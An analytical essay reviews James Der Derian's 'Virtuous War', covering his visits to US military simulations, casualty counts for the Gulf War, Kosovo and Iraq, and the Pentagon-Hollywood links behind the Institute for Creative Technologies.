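# James Der Derian's "Virtuous War" and the military-industrial-media-entertainment network

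## The book and the military exercises behind it

*Virtuous War: Mapping the Military-Industrial-Media-Entertainment Network* is a book about how the United States rehearses, fights and watches its wars. Westview Press published it in 2001, and Routledge brought out a longer second edition in 2009. James Der Derian, a scholar of international relations, studied at Oxford during the missile disputes of the late Cold War. He taught at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst in the 1990s and was a research professor at Brown University by the time of the second edition. He uses "virtuous war" to mean war that a country wages from a distance, with few or no losses of its own, and justifies by ethical aims. He came to the idea through visits to military exercises over about seven years, and much of the book describes what he found there.

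By those years the Soviet Union had gone, and no rival of the same size had replaced it. Der Derian (1997), in *The QDR, the Theater of War, and Building a Better Rat-Trap*, pointed out that the American defence budget was larger than the next ten combined. Yet that year's Quadrennial Defense Review (the "QDR" of his title, a Pentagon planning document) was still based on the assumption that the country must be ready to beat two major enemies at once. Even so, defence took no more than 3 per cent of gross domestic product. The New York Review of Books called this share astonishing, and asked whether the emphasis on avoiding casualties in war was making American power more vulnerable.

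The prevailing doctrine was the revolution in military affairs, which Andrew Marshall, director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, had promoted in a seven-page memo of August 1993. In *The Illusion of a Grand Strategy*, a newspaper article of May 2001, Der Derian summarized its claim that information technology changes the nature of war once armed forces combine it with new doctrine. In practice this meant sensors that find a target, a network that passes its position to every unit almost at once, and a guided weapon that hits it on the first attempt.

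Officers and pundits still disagreed about what the Gulf War of 1991 had proved. Some saw it as the last industrial war, which the coalition won by moving huge quantities of equipment to the desert in time. Others saw it as the first information war, won by smart bombs and near-instant communications. Der Derian (2003) noted in *War as Game* that fewer than one in ten of the weapons in that war were "smart", which tends to support the industrial reading.

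### Three kinds of simulation

Computers were also changing how the armed forces trained. Military simulations, which imitate war for training or planning, come in three kinds. In a live simulation, troops drive real vehicles over real ground but fire no live rounds. In a virtual simulation, people operate simulators, as pilots have long done in training. In a constructive simulation, people only give the orders, and a computer model moves the forces and calculates the losses.

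Der Derian's *War as Game* traces American wargaming to the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where two naval officers and an Army engineer set up the first modern system, based on a Prussian model, in 1889. In 1958 the college replaced its tiled gaming floor with an electronic system that cost more than ten million dollars and filled a three-storey building. By 2003 a single desktop computer there could outperform it. Der Derian concluded that better simulations raise the risk of mistaking war for a game.

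The worry is reasonable, but his own history also suggests that a good rehearsal can help planners see a war more clearly. By his account, the college's games anticipated almost everything about the Pacific war against Japan except the kamikaze attacks.

### In the Mojave Desert

Der Derian decided early on to do without the Pentagon's press office. In *Virtuous war/virtual theory*, an article that preceded the book, Der Derian (2000) explained that he wanted to avoid both academic abstraction and second-hand journalism, and to go where doctrine was put into practice. But he was not entirely independent. Lynch (2009), in *Book Review of ‘Virtuous War’*, describes him as an invited observer accompanied by escort officers. He carried small paperbacks of French theory by Jean Baudrillard, Paul Virilio and others in his back pocket, and more than once they led to conversations with soldiers,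 sailors and marines that went deeper than official talk.

Der Derian's first stop was the Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. He reported on Desert Hammer VI, the centre's first digitised wargame, for *Wired* in 1994. In this live simulation, every soldier and weapon carried laser sensors. Shots were pulses of light, and detectors signalled simulated deaths. Computer networks controlled the battle, remote cameras watched from the hilltops, F-16 and A-10 aircraft flew overhead, and crews simulated the launch of precision weapons. According to the Army's briefing papers, the new equipment was meant to make the force deadlier, faster and harder to kill. Soldiers from the local garrison played the enemy, a Soviet-style army called the "Krasnovians".

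Der Derian saw mainly dust from his hilltop. He spent the first morning trying to work out what the distant trails of tanks, armoured carriers and humvees meant, and admitted it was hard to tell whether the technology was working.

Der Derian nevertheless concluded in his *Wired* report that digitisation would give the Army a "cyber-deterrent", a simulation of superiority that would replace the nuclear balance of terror. Like the nuclear deterrent, it could be effective without having to function. Elon University preserves the argument in a collection of predictions from the period.

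This reasoning has a gap. Nuclear weapons deter because they have been tested many times and have destroyed two cities, but nobody had yet seen a digitised army win a war. A bluff of that kind works only until someone tests it. To show that the exercise deterred anyone, one would need evidence from the governments it was meant to frighten, and watching from a hilltop in California would not provide it.

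Der Derian was more perceptive about his own position. The Army had taken a passage about "entire literal armies online" from *War Is Virtual Hell*, by Bruce Sterling (1993), an article in the first issue of *Wired*. In an excerpt that Elon University also keeps, Der Derian wondered whether Sterling's writing and his own presence at Fort Irwin had become one more chip in the Army's motherboard. That question is fair to ask about all his visits, because he was part of the audience that an exercise needs when it is also a display.

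Der Derian had a fright in the desert when he strayed into the path of an oncoming Abrams tank. It carried only blank ammunition, but it could have run him over and killed him. Lynch reports that Der Derian treats the moment as an epiphany. Der Derian also asked one of the escorts how far the Army now was from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network becomes self-aware and sets off a nuclear war.

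Der Derian followed two digitised wargames at Fort Irwin, and the second was probably the one held in March 1997. A brigade from Fort Hood, Texas, equipped with portable computers, satellite links and networked sensors, fought the lower-tech Krasnovians to a draw. William Cohen, the new Secretary of Defense, came to watch and told the press that they had all "seen the future of warfare" and that the United States would keep its superiority over any other force for the foreseeable future.

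Der Derian found these remarks on the Defense Department's website after a tip from a colleague. He read them as a warning to possible enemies abroad and as a kind of Prozac for the public at home, a technical remedy for the anxieties of an uncertain time. He also applied to wargames the philosopher Francis Bacon's point that one advantage of simulation is that it puts opponents off their guard. A well-staged wargame can advertise strengths that an army only supposes it has and hide its real weaknesses.

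A single draw is limited evidence, since the brigade was trying out unfamiliar equipment and the Krasnovians were on their home ground. But the defence secretary proclaimed lasting superiority after a game his side did not win, and his claim is better evidence for the "cyber-deterrent" than anything Der Derian could see through the dust at Desert Hammer VI.

### Fort Knox, Hohenfels and the Synthetic Theater of War

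Der Derian went to Fort Knox, Kentucky, to observe an exercise on SIMNET, a network of plastic tank simulators whose crews fought each other in a shared digital landscape. His 2000 article mentions the visit in a single clause, but Sterling had described the same installation at more length. In Sterling's account, young tank crews in camouflage and combat boots pitched a canvas command post inside an enormous shed, among rows of silent simulators. A British exchange officer sketched the tactical situation on a plastic map overlay. The crews then fought in a digital replica of the National Training Center's terrain in the Mojave Desert.

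With SIMNET, a crew could cross the same ridges in a real tank at Fort Irwin and in a plastic simulator at Fort Knox, Kentucky. This is the most concrete support in the fieldwork for Der Derian's general claim that new technologies had collapsed the gap between the reality and the virtuality of war. But SIMNET copied only terrain and procedure. The crews at Fort Knox were in no more danger than those at Fort Irwin, and probably in less, since a simulator couldn't run anyone over.

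Der Derian visited the Army's training centre in Hohenfels, in southern Germany, while the First Armored Division was rehearsing its humanitarian intervention in Bosnia, an exercise he called a "peacegame". The division went into Bosnia at the end of 1995, so the visit took place around then. At Hohenfels, unlike at Fort Irwin and Fort Knox, the Army was using its simulations to prepare for a mission with a declared moral purpose. The book needs such cases to support the word "virtuous" in its title.

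He had also heard a quite different view of what Bosnia required at a seminar in London, where Mary Kaldor of the London School of Economics told him that any lasting remedy would need less media attention to the violence and more to the nonviolent work of civic groups, as Lynch recounts. It is hard to practise that kind of remedy in a military exercise with an armoured division.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was meanwhile building the more ambitious Synthetic Theater of War. It was to combine live, virtual and constructive simulations, so that troops in a desert, crews in simulators and battalions that existed only in a computer model would fight in the same battle and respond to each other in real time. A commander following the battle on a screen might not be able to tell which units had people in them.

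That prospect suits Der Derian's argument very well, perhaps too well. He went to Virginia to learn how DARPA was creating the system, so his visit is evidence of what the agency wanted, but not of how well the system ran or whether commanders who used it lost track of which soldiers were real.

Der Derian also visited Central Command in Tampa, Florida, where gamers were programming the lessons of the Gulf War for the next war, and Orlando and Hollywood, where the armed forces dealt with the simulation and film industries.

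### San Francisco Bay and Vicenza

In 1999 the Navy and the Marines occupied parts of the San Francisco Bay area for an experiment called Urban Warrior. Unlike a desert range, the area still had its inhabitants in it. *Damage, Unincorporated*, Part Two (2011), an essay from The Disorder of Things on three books about high-technology war, calls the experiment a grand virtual war with fake protests, and real protests took place as well.

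The exercise in the Bay Area included people playing protesters because its planners assumed that an intervention force in a city would meet an angry crowd. The script shows that they pictured the people among whom they expected to fight as a problem for the troops to manage. Real protesters also objected to the exercise. The presence of both groups suited Der Derian's theme, the confusion of the staged and the actual, but the example is slightly misleading because the real protesters presumably had no doubt that their own protest was real.

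Der Derian's last military stop was Vicenza, in northern Italy, where he went to compare the claims made for NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo with its outcome. The campaign had ended in June 1999, and this was the only stop on his list where he was looking back at a recent war. It was a difficult case for sceptics because, according to The Nation's *Kosovo*, it may have been the first war in history in which the winners suffered no combat casualties.

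Der Derian contrasted that with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An unnamed NATO representative had explained that the alliance hit what it was aiming for but had not meant to hit the embassy. Der Derian saw this as a case of satellite positioning making weapons smarter and diplomacy dumber. The example is a good one because the weapon did what its makers promised, and more precision would not have corrected the mistaken choice of target.

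He also interviewed Wesley Clark, the general who had commanded this model virtuous war, the day before Clark retired from the army. With one day left, Clark probably had little reason to recite the official line, and he may have had some reason for bitterness. The Nation relates that within weeks of the victory, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff telephoned to tell him he was losing his command, and that Clark said of the victory that "it didn't feel like" one. The Disorder of Things counts him among the figures in these books who seem firm that civilians must control military power.

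### Andrew Marshall and the "mud soldiers"

Der Derian's other notable interview was with Andrew Marshall, around 1996. Marshall had been a nuclear expert at the RAND Corporation from 1949, and President Nixon had put him in charge of the Office of Net Assessment, where he stayed even though several defence secretaries tried to remove him. Admirers spoke of the "church of St. Andrew". He was known for saying little. At a seminar on future war that he sponsored, he mumbled an introduction, sat silent for two days, and spoke again only at the end, when he advised that too little imagination is better than too much when thinking about the future.

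Marshall talked to Der Derian about Asia and about Europe between the world wars. His teams were studying how Britain, then the leading power, had failed to build effective strategies around the tank, the aeroplane and the radio, while Germany succeeded and overran most of the continent. The 1920s, he said, "turned out to be a period of illusion". He drew the lesson for the United States that a complacent leader can lose its position to a "peer competitor" that gets ahead in technology.

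Marshall's argument is more careful than Cohen's. Cohen thought that technology had already made the country safe, while Marshall feared that the country would believe this. Der Derian objected to Marshall's argument on different grounds. He thought Marshall might have the power to make his vision of the enemy real, whether or not it was true. An arms programme against a future rival can help to create one. But Der Derian also observed that the bargaining and local interests in defence policy-making tend to defeat grand visions, even those of presidents.

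During the exercises, Der Derian met open dissent and "secret battles" inside the services, in which those he called "mud soldiers" fought a rearguard action against the "virtuous warriors". By 2001 he described a similar split in the defence industry, between a "heavy-metal" party that favoured tanks, ships and planes and an "electronica" party that preferred precision munitions, remote sensors and robots.

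I don't read the split as one between honest fighters and dreamers, because careers, budgets and bases depended on the outcome and the labels don't fit neatly. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, called himself a mud soldier but had spent much of his time before that war on computer wargames. The dissent is still among the most valuable things Der Derian found, because no press office would have staged it for him and because it shows that the armed forces were not united in moving towards virtual war.

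### What a visitor can and cannot see

Visits like these are good evidence of how officers talk about war when a curious outsider asks, which enemies and crowds they rehearse against, what they count as success, and how far the official account of an exercise departs from its result.

The exercises are poor evidence for the claim that gives the book most of its moral force. In *Virtuous War*, Der Derian (2001) wrote that in simulated preparations for war "one learns how to kill but not to take responsibility for it". He rightly presented this as a high risk rather than an established effect. Testing it would require following soldiers from the simulator into combat and comparing their behavior there with that of soldiers trained in other ways. Nothing at Fort Irwin or Fort Knox could settle the matter because, as Der Derian himself said of the Mojave, the difference between life and death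 was nowhere in sight. Realistic training may even make soldiers more careful about whom they shoot.

The Disorder of Things complains that the book also lacks a sociological account of how the people involved think about virtue and use the language of it, and adds that perhaps they don't. Der Derian could have used the access he had to provide this account.

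## Virtuous war: why high-technology war looks bloodless and right

Der Derian defines virtuous war as a technical ability combined with an ethical duty to use it. He writes of "no or minimal casualties" without specifying whose, but his examples are all American or NATO deaths, so he evidently meant the attacking side's.

The term "virtuous war" draws on the shared history of "virtual" and "virtuous". In the Middle Ages, Der Derian explained, both words referred to a power that a divine being has by nature, and both carried moral weight. "Virtual" later became a neutral, technical word, while "virtuous" stayed moral but lost the sense of a power to influence things. Der Derian thought American policy was joining the two again by using military technology to bring about ethical change. This history explains why he didn't just use "virtual war", which the writer Michael Ignatieff had just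 used for something narrower in Prospect's *Virtual war* (2000).

Der Derian pointed out that distance from the fighting was not new, since the telephone had let First World War generals send hundreds of thousands of men to their deaths from the safety of a chateau. He wrote that the "virtualization of violence" was not a revolution "on its own" but could become one in combination with a new duty to spread democracy. In the book, a year later, he added an economic motive, the spread of neoliberal markets.

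Der Derian argues that networks and precision weapons let a rich country strike from afar and lose almost none of its own people. Its soldiers rehearse and fight on screens much like the ones the public watches, so the enemy's dead go unseen and people learn to kill without learning to take responsibility for it. Defending human rights and democracy gives the country a reason to fight. Such a war still kills people, but it is easier to choose because it looks both clean and right.

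### Counting the dead

In his 2000 article, Der Derian reported 270 American deaths in the Gulf War, more than half of them in accidents, and 18 in the 1993 raid in Mogadishu, Somalia. He reported no NATO deaths in Kosovo, apart from accidents.

Official figures for the Gulf War are higher. The Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2020) lists 299 American deaths in Desert Storm, the combat phase, with 148 from hostile action and 151 from other causes. Including Desert Shield, the build-up before it, brings the total to 383. "More than half" therefore still holds, though only just if the build-up is left out. In Somalia, 43 Americans died between 1992 and 1994, 29 of them through hostile action, so the raid accounts for less than half of the deaths there. These differences do little to weaken his point, since the same report lists 58,220 American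 deaths in Vietnam.

Der Derian was less careful about deaths on the other side. In *War as Game* (2003), he wrote that there were still no solid numbers for dead Iraqis, Somalis or Serbs. That was already wrong for civilians in Yugoslavia. Human Rights Watch had sent a team to Serbia and Montenegro in August 1999, which visited 91 cities, towns and villages in twenty days. The organization confirmed 90 incidents in which NATO bombs had killed a total of 488 to 527 civilians. American officials had admitted to only 20 or 30 such incidents, while Yugoslav estimates of the civilian dead ranged from 1,200 to 5,000.

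A later name-by-name count, the Humanitarian Law Center's *Human losses in NATO bombing of Serbia and Montenegro*, records 755 deaths, of whom 450 were civilians and 305 were members of armed forces. The civilians included 217 Albanians, the people NATO had gone to war to protect.

So the count of deaths in Kosovo is 755 to zero, excluding accidents. That supports Der Derian's claim that virtuous war "is still about killing". But about three civilians died for every two combatants, far below the ratio of eight to one that he gave in 2003 as typical of modern war.

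According to the Humanitarian Law Center's *Human losses during the NATO bombing* (2012), 9,401 people died or disappeared in the conflict between 24 March and 10 June 1999, and 6,511 of them were Kosovo Albanian civilians. NATO killed about one in twelve of the total. Duda's *Virtual War*, a short review of Ignatieff's book of the same name, observed that Serbian units killed thousands of Kosovars during the bombing. Duda thought that ground troops were the obvious way to stop them, but that sending them was politically impossible.

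Forces that NATO was unwilling to face on the ground killed most of the people who died in Kosovo in the spring of 1999. This is arguably a more serious charge against NATO's way of fighting than any based on its bombing. Der Derian's concept of virtuous war doesn't capture it well, because he was looking for deaths that the attacker causes and hides.

### Precision, and who carries the risk

According to Ignatieff's figures in Prospect, guided weapons, still rare in the Gulf War, made up 35 per cent of the ordnance dropped in the Kosovo campaign. Der Derian put the share at just under 70 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He thought greater precision also made mistakes more lethal, and cited an American team in Afghanistan that gave its own coordinates to a satellite-guided bomb, which killed three soldiers.

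Even so, precision weapons probably kill fewer civilians than unguided ones. The best evidence in the Human Rights Watch inquiry concerns cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. They killed some 90 to 150 civilians, between a sixth and a third of all the civilian dead, in no more than twelve of the 90 incidents. Some of those people would presumably have lived if NATO had used guided weapons instead. Belgrade, which NATO attacked only with precision weapons, had as many fatal incidents as any other city, but it was also the capital and had many targets.

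Wanting one's own soldiers to survive is not a vice either. A general who accepted more deaths among his troops to look braver would deserve blame. The trouble starts when keeping soldiers safe puts other people in danger. NATO's pilots flew high, and Human Rights Watch asked whether this had stopped them from telling refugee convoys from military ones, but found too little evidence to decide. If it did, NATO achieved its "zero" partly by putting people on the road below in greater danger.

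### Killing on a screen

According to Der Derian, General Norman Schwarzkopf learned in 1988 that Iraq was using software from an American company to run wargames of an invasion of Kuwait. He prepared his own wargame, Internal Look '90, which his headquarters in Tampa ran in July 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait while the wargame was still going on. Schwarzkopf recalled in his memoirs that his staff often confused messages about the real invasion with messages from the simulated one.

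In the book, as Lynch recounts, this story introduces Der Derian's paradox that better simulations are easier to confuse with war.

The staff in Tampa were unsure which messages were real, but the story doesn't show that anyone there had become indifferent to death, which is the claim that matters morally. A staff that had just rehearsed a war in the region may also have been quicker to respond to one. In 2003 a different problem turned up. About a week into the invasion of Iraq, General William Wallace, a corps commander, remarked that the enemy was "a bit different" from the one in the wargames. Der Derian used the remark as an epigraph to *War as Game*, but Wallace had noticed an error in the game rather than confused it with the war.

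Der Derian also cited a television interview from the Gulf War, in which the journalist Cokie Roberts asked Schwarzkopf whether pictures that looked like a video game left people with no sense of the horrors of war. Schwarzkopf replied that human lives were being lost and that nobody should be frivolous "at this stage of the game". Der Derian took the phrase as proof that neither the military nor the public could still tell war from gaming. It is weak evidence for that claim, because the phrase is a common idiom and Schwarzkopf's point was that people were dying.

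Der Derian had stronger evidence in what officials declined to count. "You know, we don't do body counts," General Tommy Franks said during the war in Afghanistan. Two weeks into the Iraq war, Central Command's spokesman could give the number of American and British dead (73) but said that the Iraqi numbers "are not knowable". The military's choice not to look for the enemy's dead was enough to keep them out of sight, even without a screen.

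The claim about responsibility is harder to judge. In Kosovo, as Ignatieff reported in Prospect, military lawyers sat at computer terminals with the text of the Geneva Conventions on screen and reviewed each of more than 500 targets, asking whether it was military, whether the means were proportionate and what the risk to civilians was. This was also war on a screen, but it involved more formal accountability than the air war over Vietnam, when lawyers had no part in choosing targets. Legal review may still let everyone else in the chain feel excused, but the cause would then be the review rather than simulation.

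Der Derian suggested that rehearsed killing could split the self in people with a "predisposed" pathology. He gave as examples Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, the Oklahoma City bomber, and one of the killers at Columbine High School. These extreme examples don't help his argument. Milosevic is an odd choice because his forces did much of their killing at close range and didn't need simulators to do it.

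### When the dead come back into view

Der Derian's account of Somalia is evidence against the idea that screens hide death. He wrote that a picture of a starving child drew American troops into the country, and that pictures of a dead American soldier being dragged through the streets hastened their departure. Yet he listed the Mogadishu raid as a prototype of virtuous war. If it was one, it failed because people saw the body of one of the 18 dead.

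Other people's dead have moved Western opinion too, although one might object that this body was American and that the Somali dead moved nobody. Ignatieff recounts in Prospect how American bombers hit the Amiriyah bunker in Baghdad in February 1991 and killed 300 women and children. The Iraqi government invited Western television crews in, opinion turned against the bombing, and the coalition cut it back. In 1999 crews filmed a train on a bombed bridge and refugee convoys that NATO had struck. By the end of the campaign, support for further bombing had fallen below 50 per cent for the first time, although NATO had lost nobody in combat.

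Such pictures can change how a war is fought as well as whether people support it. In May 1999, days after NATO cluster bombs killed civilians in the city of Nis, the White House ordered American forces to stop using the weapons, according to officials Human Rights Watch interviewed. Britain continued to use them.

Der Derian's statement that virtuous war has an "unsurpassed power to commute death" is therefore too strong, and Ignatieff's version is more accurate. A single image can undo support for a mission, so the military tries to keep such images off the screen, while the weaker side tries to get them shown and sometimes succeeds.

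### The enemy as a wanted man

A war for human rights cannot easily be a war against a people, so individuals have to stand in for them as the enemy. In the late 1990s the State Department put up a web page styled like an FBI wanted poster, offering five million dollars for information that would bring Milosevic and the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadzic and Ratko Mladic before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Der Derian saw in this a general rule of virtuous war, that the better the intention, the more narrowly the enemy has to be defined, until only a "criminalized demon" is left.

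He was right that the enemy had been reduced to a few individuals, but the word "demon" wrongly suggests that their crimes were invented for the audience. The tribunal later convicted Karadzic and Mladic of genocide. Naming the guilty can also be fairer than blaming a whole nation, as earlier wars routinely did. The main problem is that the bombs kill people other than the wanted men. Nearly all of the 755 people in the Humanitarian Law Center's census were civilians, conscripts, police or soldiers for whom nobody had offered a reward.

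The wanted poster also implies that the leader will be removed, which a limited war may not achieve. Ignatieff noticed that Western governments demonized Saddam Hussein and Milosevic but left them in power, because they preferred a bad state to no state at all. In 2003 the United States abandoned that compromise and made removing the leader part of its war plan, opening the invasion of Iraq with a "decapitation strike" aimed at the leadership.

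### Is a cheap war easier to choose?

Ignatieff called Kosovo a "virtual war" for citizens of NATO countries, who watched it as spectators and had no more at stake than in a football match. Nobody faced conscription, and neither national survival nor the economy depended on the result. The victory was virtual too, because the agreement that ended the bombing left Kosovo's status undefined. Ignatieff feared that democracies might stay peaceful only as long as war was risky for their own people.

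Ignatieff's concept has little to do with the simulators and wargames that interested Der Derian. The two men also differed about morality. Ignatieff still defended the Kosovo war and thought that force, once used, should be decisive. He considered human rights a good reason for using force, but one that governments could abuse, and he wanted parliaments and a reformed UN Security Council to act as a check. Der Derian treated this good reason as part of what makes virtuous war dangerous.

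Neither of them showed that low expected losses make a country readier to fight. Ignatieff himself noted that British governments had not consulted parliament over Korea, Suez, the Falklands or the Gulf, so weak restraints on the executive are older than precision weapons. Rwanda is also a problem for their argument, because the moral case for intervening was overwhelming and the powers that had the new technology stayed out. Perhaps this was because missiles are of little use against machetes. If so, low expected losses change which wars a country chooses as much as how many it fights.

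Fear of casualties can also bring on a war. In Ignatieff's interpretation, Milosevic gambled that NATO was unwilling to fight a ground campaign, and NATO then had to bomb to prove that it was serious. A proper test of how expected casualties affect voters' support for a war would describe the same intervention, with the same cause, to comparable groups of voters and vary only the expected losses.

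### Iraq

By 2003 Der Derian described virtuous war as a theatrical production, with auditions in the Balkans, a dress rehearsal in Afghanistan, and the main stage in Iraq. He called the Iraq war "a stupid game" and predicted that it would waste lives, resources and America's standing, while television was still replaying the fall of Saddam's statue. By the time American forces took Baghdad, 138 American and British troops had died. From his own search of news reports, he put the Iraqi dead at 2,000 to 10,000 soldiers and 1,000 to 3,000 civilians.

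The war fitted the pattern up to that point, but then it went on for years. Deaths of American service members from all causes worldwide rose from 796 in 1999 to 1,953 in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2007 figure includes deaths in Afghanistan and from ordinary accidents, but it is still too high to call minimal.

According to the publisher's summary of the new text in Der Derian's second edition, a misguided faith in virtuous war led to a flawed response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to disaster in Iraq. Virtuous war here is something that leaders believe in, and it can do damage because the belief is false. One could instead conclude that Iraq wasn't a virtuous war at all, since it was neither distant nor cheap. Lynch thinks events bore out the first edition, and points to the "evangelical" tone of the Bush administration's National Security Strategy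 of 2002.

This reading is plausible. The invasion plan called for three fewer divisions than the Pentagon's traditionalists had recommended, as one would expect from planners who trusted in speed and precision. But the concept becomes hard to refute if Kosovo supports it because nobody in NATO died in combat and Iraq supports it because thousands of Americans did. Supporting it requires evidence that leaders chose the war because they expected few casualties, and the number of divisions is only a first piece of that evidence.

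As The Disorder of Things complains, the second edition also barely deals with the Army's later turn to counterinsurgency, in which it sent social scientists into the field to explain local culture to soldiers. Der Derian did take this up elsewhere, in Human Terrain, a documentary he co-directed, and in a lecture where he warned of "unintended and tragic consequences" when war goes "virtual and cultural" in the name of justice.

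### Missing victims and a missing ethics

The Disorder of Things makes a more serious complaint about Der Derian and two other writers on high-technology war, which is that the people attacked in these wars seem to have vanished from their books. Der Derian remarks that virtuous war "defers" human suffering instead of avoiding it, but according to the essay, he then puts off discussing that suffering himself.

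Der Derian has a partial answer. He protested repeatedly that nobody counted the enemy's dead, and he insisted that virtuous war was no less bloody for those on "the short end of the big technological stick". But he did little to remedy the omission himself. For his own inquiry into the Kosovo campaign, he went to Vicenza, while Human Rights Watch researchers went from one bomb site to the next. *Virtuous War* would have been a better book if he had spent a few weeks in Nis.

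The same essay finds no developed ethics in the book either, which seems right. Der Derian ends the first edition by asking how to live close to others and vulnerable to them, a good question that he says virtuous war cannot answer. He doesn't say whether NATO should have bombed Yugoslavia, sent an army or stayed out, so a reader who accepts everything he says about screens and simulators still won't know how to respond to a similar crisis.

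Lynch warns of technological determinism, the view that machines rather than people drive history. He thinks Der Derian underestimates how much deliberate political effort it took to roll back social democracy in the 1980s and to spread free markets afterwards. If people brought these changes about, other people can oppose them, and Lynch thinks the book doesn't adequately discuss how.

"On its own, no" is a direct reply to this, and so are the quarrels inside the armed services that Der Derian reported. But his writing wasn't always consistent with that reply. In *War as Game* he writes that the strategy of virtuous war has "a logic of its own", and he describes a war "with no rational origin but the game itself". The same article quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, denying at a press conference that he had designed the war plan. Rumsfeld had good reason to want the plan to look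 as if nobody in particular had made it, and Der Derian's language somewhat supports that impression.

Banta tries to supply some of the missing ethics in *‘Virtuous war’ and the emergence of jus post bellum* (2010). He groups several scholars under Der Derian's phrase, though he admits that none of them call themselves virtuous war thinkers. They argue that the just war tradition, which sets moral limits on when and how states may fight, now permits high-technology states to wage wars that are in fact unjust. Banta takes this danger seriously but keeps the tradition, because he thinks its commitment to restraining war by moral argument is still the best starting point.

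He proposes instead to extend it by adding a third set of rules, *jus post bellum*, or justice after war, to those on just cause and just means. He thinks the reality of virtuous war has made this third set necessary, and Iraq shows why. Banta's notes cite an estimate that the aftermath of the invasion called for around 500,000 troops, and a report that Washington had no full plan for it. A government that had to include the occupation in its estimate of what a war would require would find it harder to believe that the war would require little.

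## The military-industrial-media-entertainment network

Der Derian thought that war looks easier than it is partly because of the organizations that prepare it and show it. He called these organizations and the links between them the military-industrial-media-entertainment network, or MIME-NET. He adapted the name from President Dwight D. Eisenhower, a former general, who warned in his farewell address of January 1961 against the "unwarranted influence" of a "military-industrial complex", meaning the armed forces and the companies that arm them. The second edition of *Virtuous War* reprints the whole address. In his 2000 article, Der Derian highlighted a less famous warning from the address, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

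Der Derian added the news media and the entertainment industry to Eisenhower's military-industrial complex, and with them a different kind of power, which he called "seductive captivation". Eisenhower had hoped that an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry" would keep the complex in check. The industries Der Derian added inform and amuse those citizens, so if he is right, Eisenhower's remedy is less likely to work.

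Der Derian also changed "complex" to "network". Lynch connects this with the sociologist Manuel Castells, whom the book never names, and who locates power in flows rather than in the places where it accumulates. On this view, power depends on what passes between organizations, such as money, software, people or pictures. But Der Derian doesn't say how much has to pass before two organizations belong to the network. Thomas Messer, who reviewed the second edition for E-International Relations, reports Der Derian's view that definitions "close down rather than open up" debate. That doesn't justify omitting a threshold, because without one any company that ever sold the Army a computer would belong to the network.

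### What Der Derian says is new

Der Derian admitted that it would be "historically specious" to call the relationship wholly new. Henry Ford copied the Royal Navy's methods for mass-producing cannon and ships, and the Hollywood studios copied Ford when they brought actors, films and cinemas under one management. Der Derian also traced the computer to wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, computer networks to early air defence systems, and television to radar. The link between television and radar is loose, since the BBC was broadcasting television before the war.

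Der Derian saw something "qualitatively new" in the network's power "seamlessly to merge the production, representation and execution of war". He seems to use "production" for weapons and training, "representation" for the pictures, and "execution" for the fighting. His claim implies that the same tools and images serve to prepare a war, show it and fight it, until people can no longer tell the original from the copy. This goes further than saying that soldiers, film-makers and reporters help each other.

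The weaker claim would not have been new, because other critics had already extended Eisenhower's phrase to the media. Andersen and Mirrlees cite two of them in *Introduction*, which opens a 2014 journal issue on media and militarism. The media scholar Herbert Schiller wrote of a "military-industrial-communications complex" in 1969. A year later Senator J. William Fulbright attacked the "Pentagon Propaganda machine", which recruited private firms to make films, television shows and exhibits. Andersen and Mirrlees date the partnership itself to the First World War, when the government's Creel Committee toured propaganda films around the country and Hollywood stars promoted war bonds.

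Those critics were mainly concerned with how the military sells war, so Der Derian's claim to have found something different depends on the word "execution". The best evidence for that claim would be a case where something that entertains or informs the public also helps to fight.

### Orlando, Disney and Doom

Most of his examples fall short of that, though they do show contact between the military and industry. In Orlando, Florida, he watched officers and corporate leaders show off their information technology at joint conferences on simulation. He also visited the Army's Simulation, Training and Instrumentation Command (STRICOM), which he called probably the most unusual command post in the military. His article gives no contracts or sums for either, so it doesn't show what the two sides bought from each other.

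GCN's *Army enlists Hollywood for some training help* (2001) describes one of these conferences in more detail. Film-makers, including *Grease* director Randal Kleiser, explained how they were making virtual-reality programs for combat training. The Army paid the film-makers for their expertise.

Der Derian's other speaker from the film world was Bran Ferren, the former head of Disney's "Imagineers", who gave the keynote address at an annual meeting of the military and industry. This is thin evidence, because a speech by a former employee doesn't commit Disney to anything, though the organizers evidently wanted to hear from someone with Disney's experience.

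Software passed from the entertainment industry to the armed forces when Marines used the video game *Doom* to train in their four-person fire teams. Der Derian doesn't say that the game's makers had any part in this, and an army can use a commercial game without working with the company that made it. Software also moved the other way, when simulations for training fighter pilots were used in the special effects of the alien-invasion film *Independence Day*. In both cases, the shared software was used for training and entertainment, not in combat.

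### The Institute for Creative Technologies

Der Derian's travels ended at the University of Southern California, where the Pentagon and Hollywood announced a joint Institute for Creative Technologies. The institute is his strongest example of a link between the military and the entertainment industry, and the people who built it have since described how it began.

In 1996 the National Research Council held a workshop in Irvine, California, on linking entertainment and defence. About sixty people came, half of them from the entertainment industry, according to *‘Go Build the Holodeck’*, a history by Hill, the institute's present director. Richard Lindheim, a television executive at Paramount, attended. He asked "Propaganda films?" when a colleague first told him that the Defense Department wanted to explore a relationship with Hollywood.

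According to Lindheim (2024), in *Richard Lindheim Remembers ICT’s Early Days*, the government was spending billions on training games that young soldiers found badly designed. Anita Jones, the Pentagon's head of research, wondered whether the military could adapt commercial games instead. Lindheim suggested teaching officers to make decisions through an interactive story that changed with their choices. If an officer strayed too far from the plot, a thunderstorm or a road accident would block the way. His team won a contract to build a pilot version for a Washington college for promising officers, since renamed after Eisenhower.

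The Army then decided to set up a permanent institute and chose a university as neutral ground. In August 1999 it awarded USC a five-year contract worth $45 million, according to Nextgov's *Army turns to Hollywood for realism* (2000). This is consistent with Der Derian's figure of "over $40 million". The guests at the opening included Stan Lee, the creator of Spider-Man, and Elliott Gould, who starred in *MASH*. The first staff came from Disney, Paramount and universities, and a *Star Trek* designer built the interior. Lindheim, the first director, said the aim was to "mix showbiz with science", according to The Nation's *The Army’s Dream Lab*.

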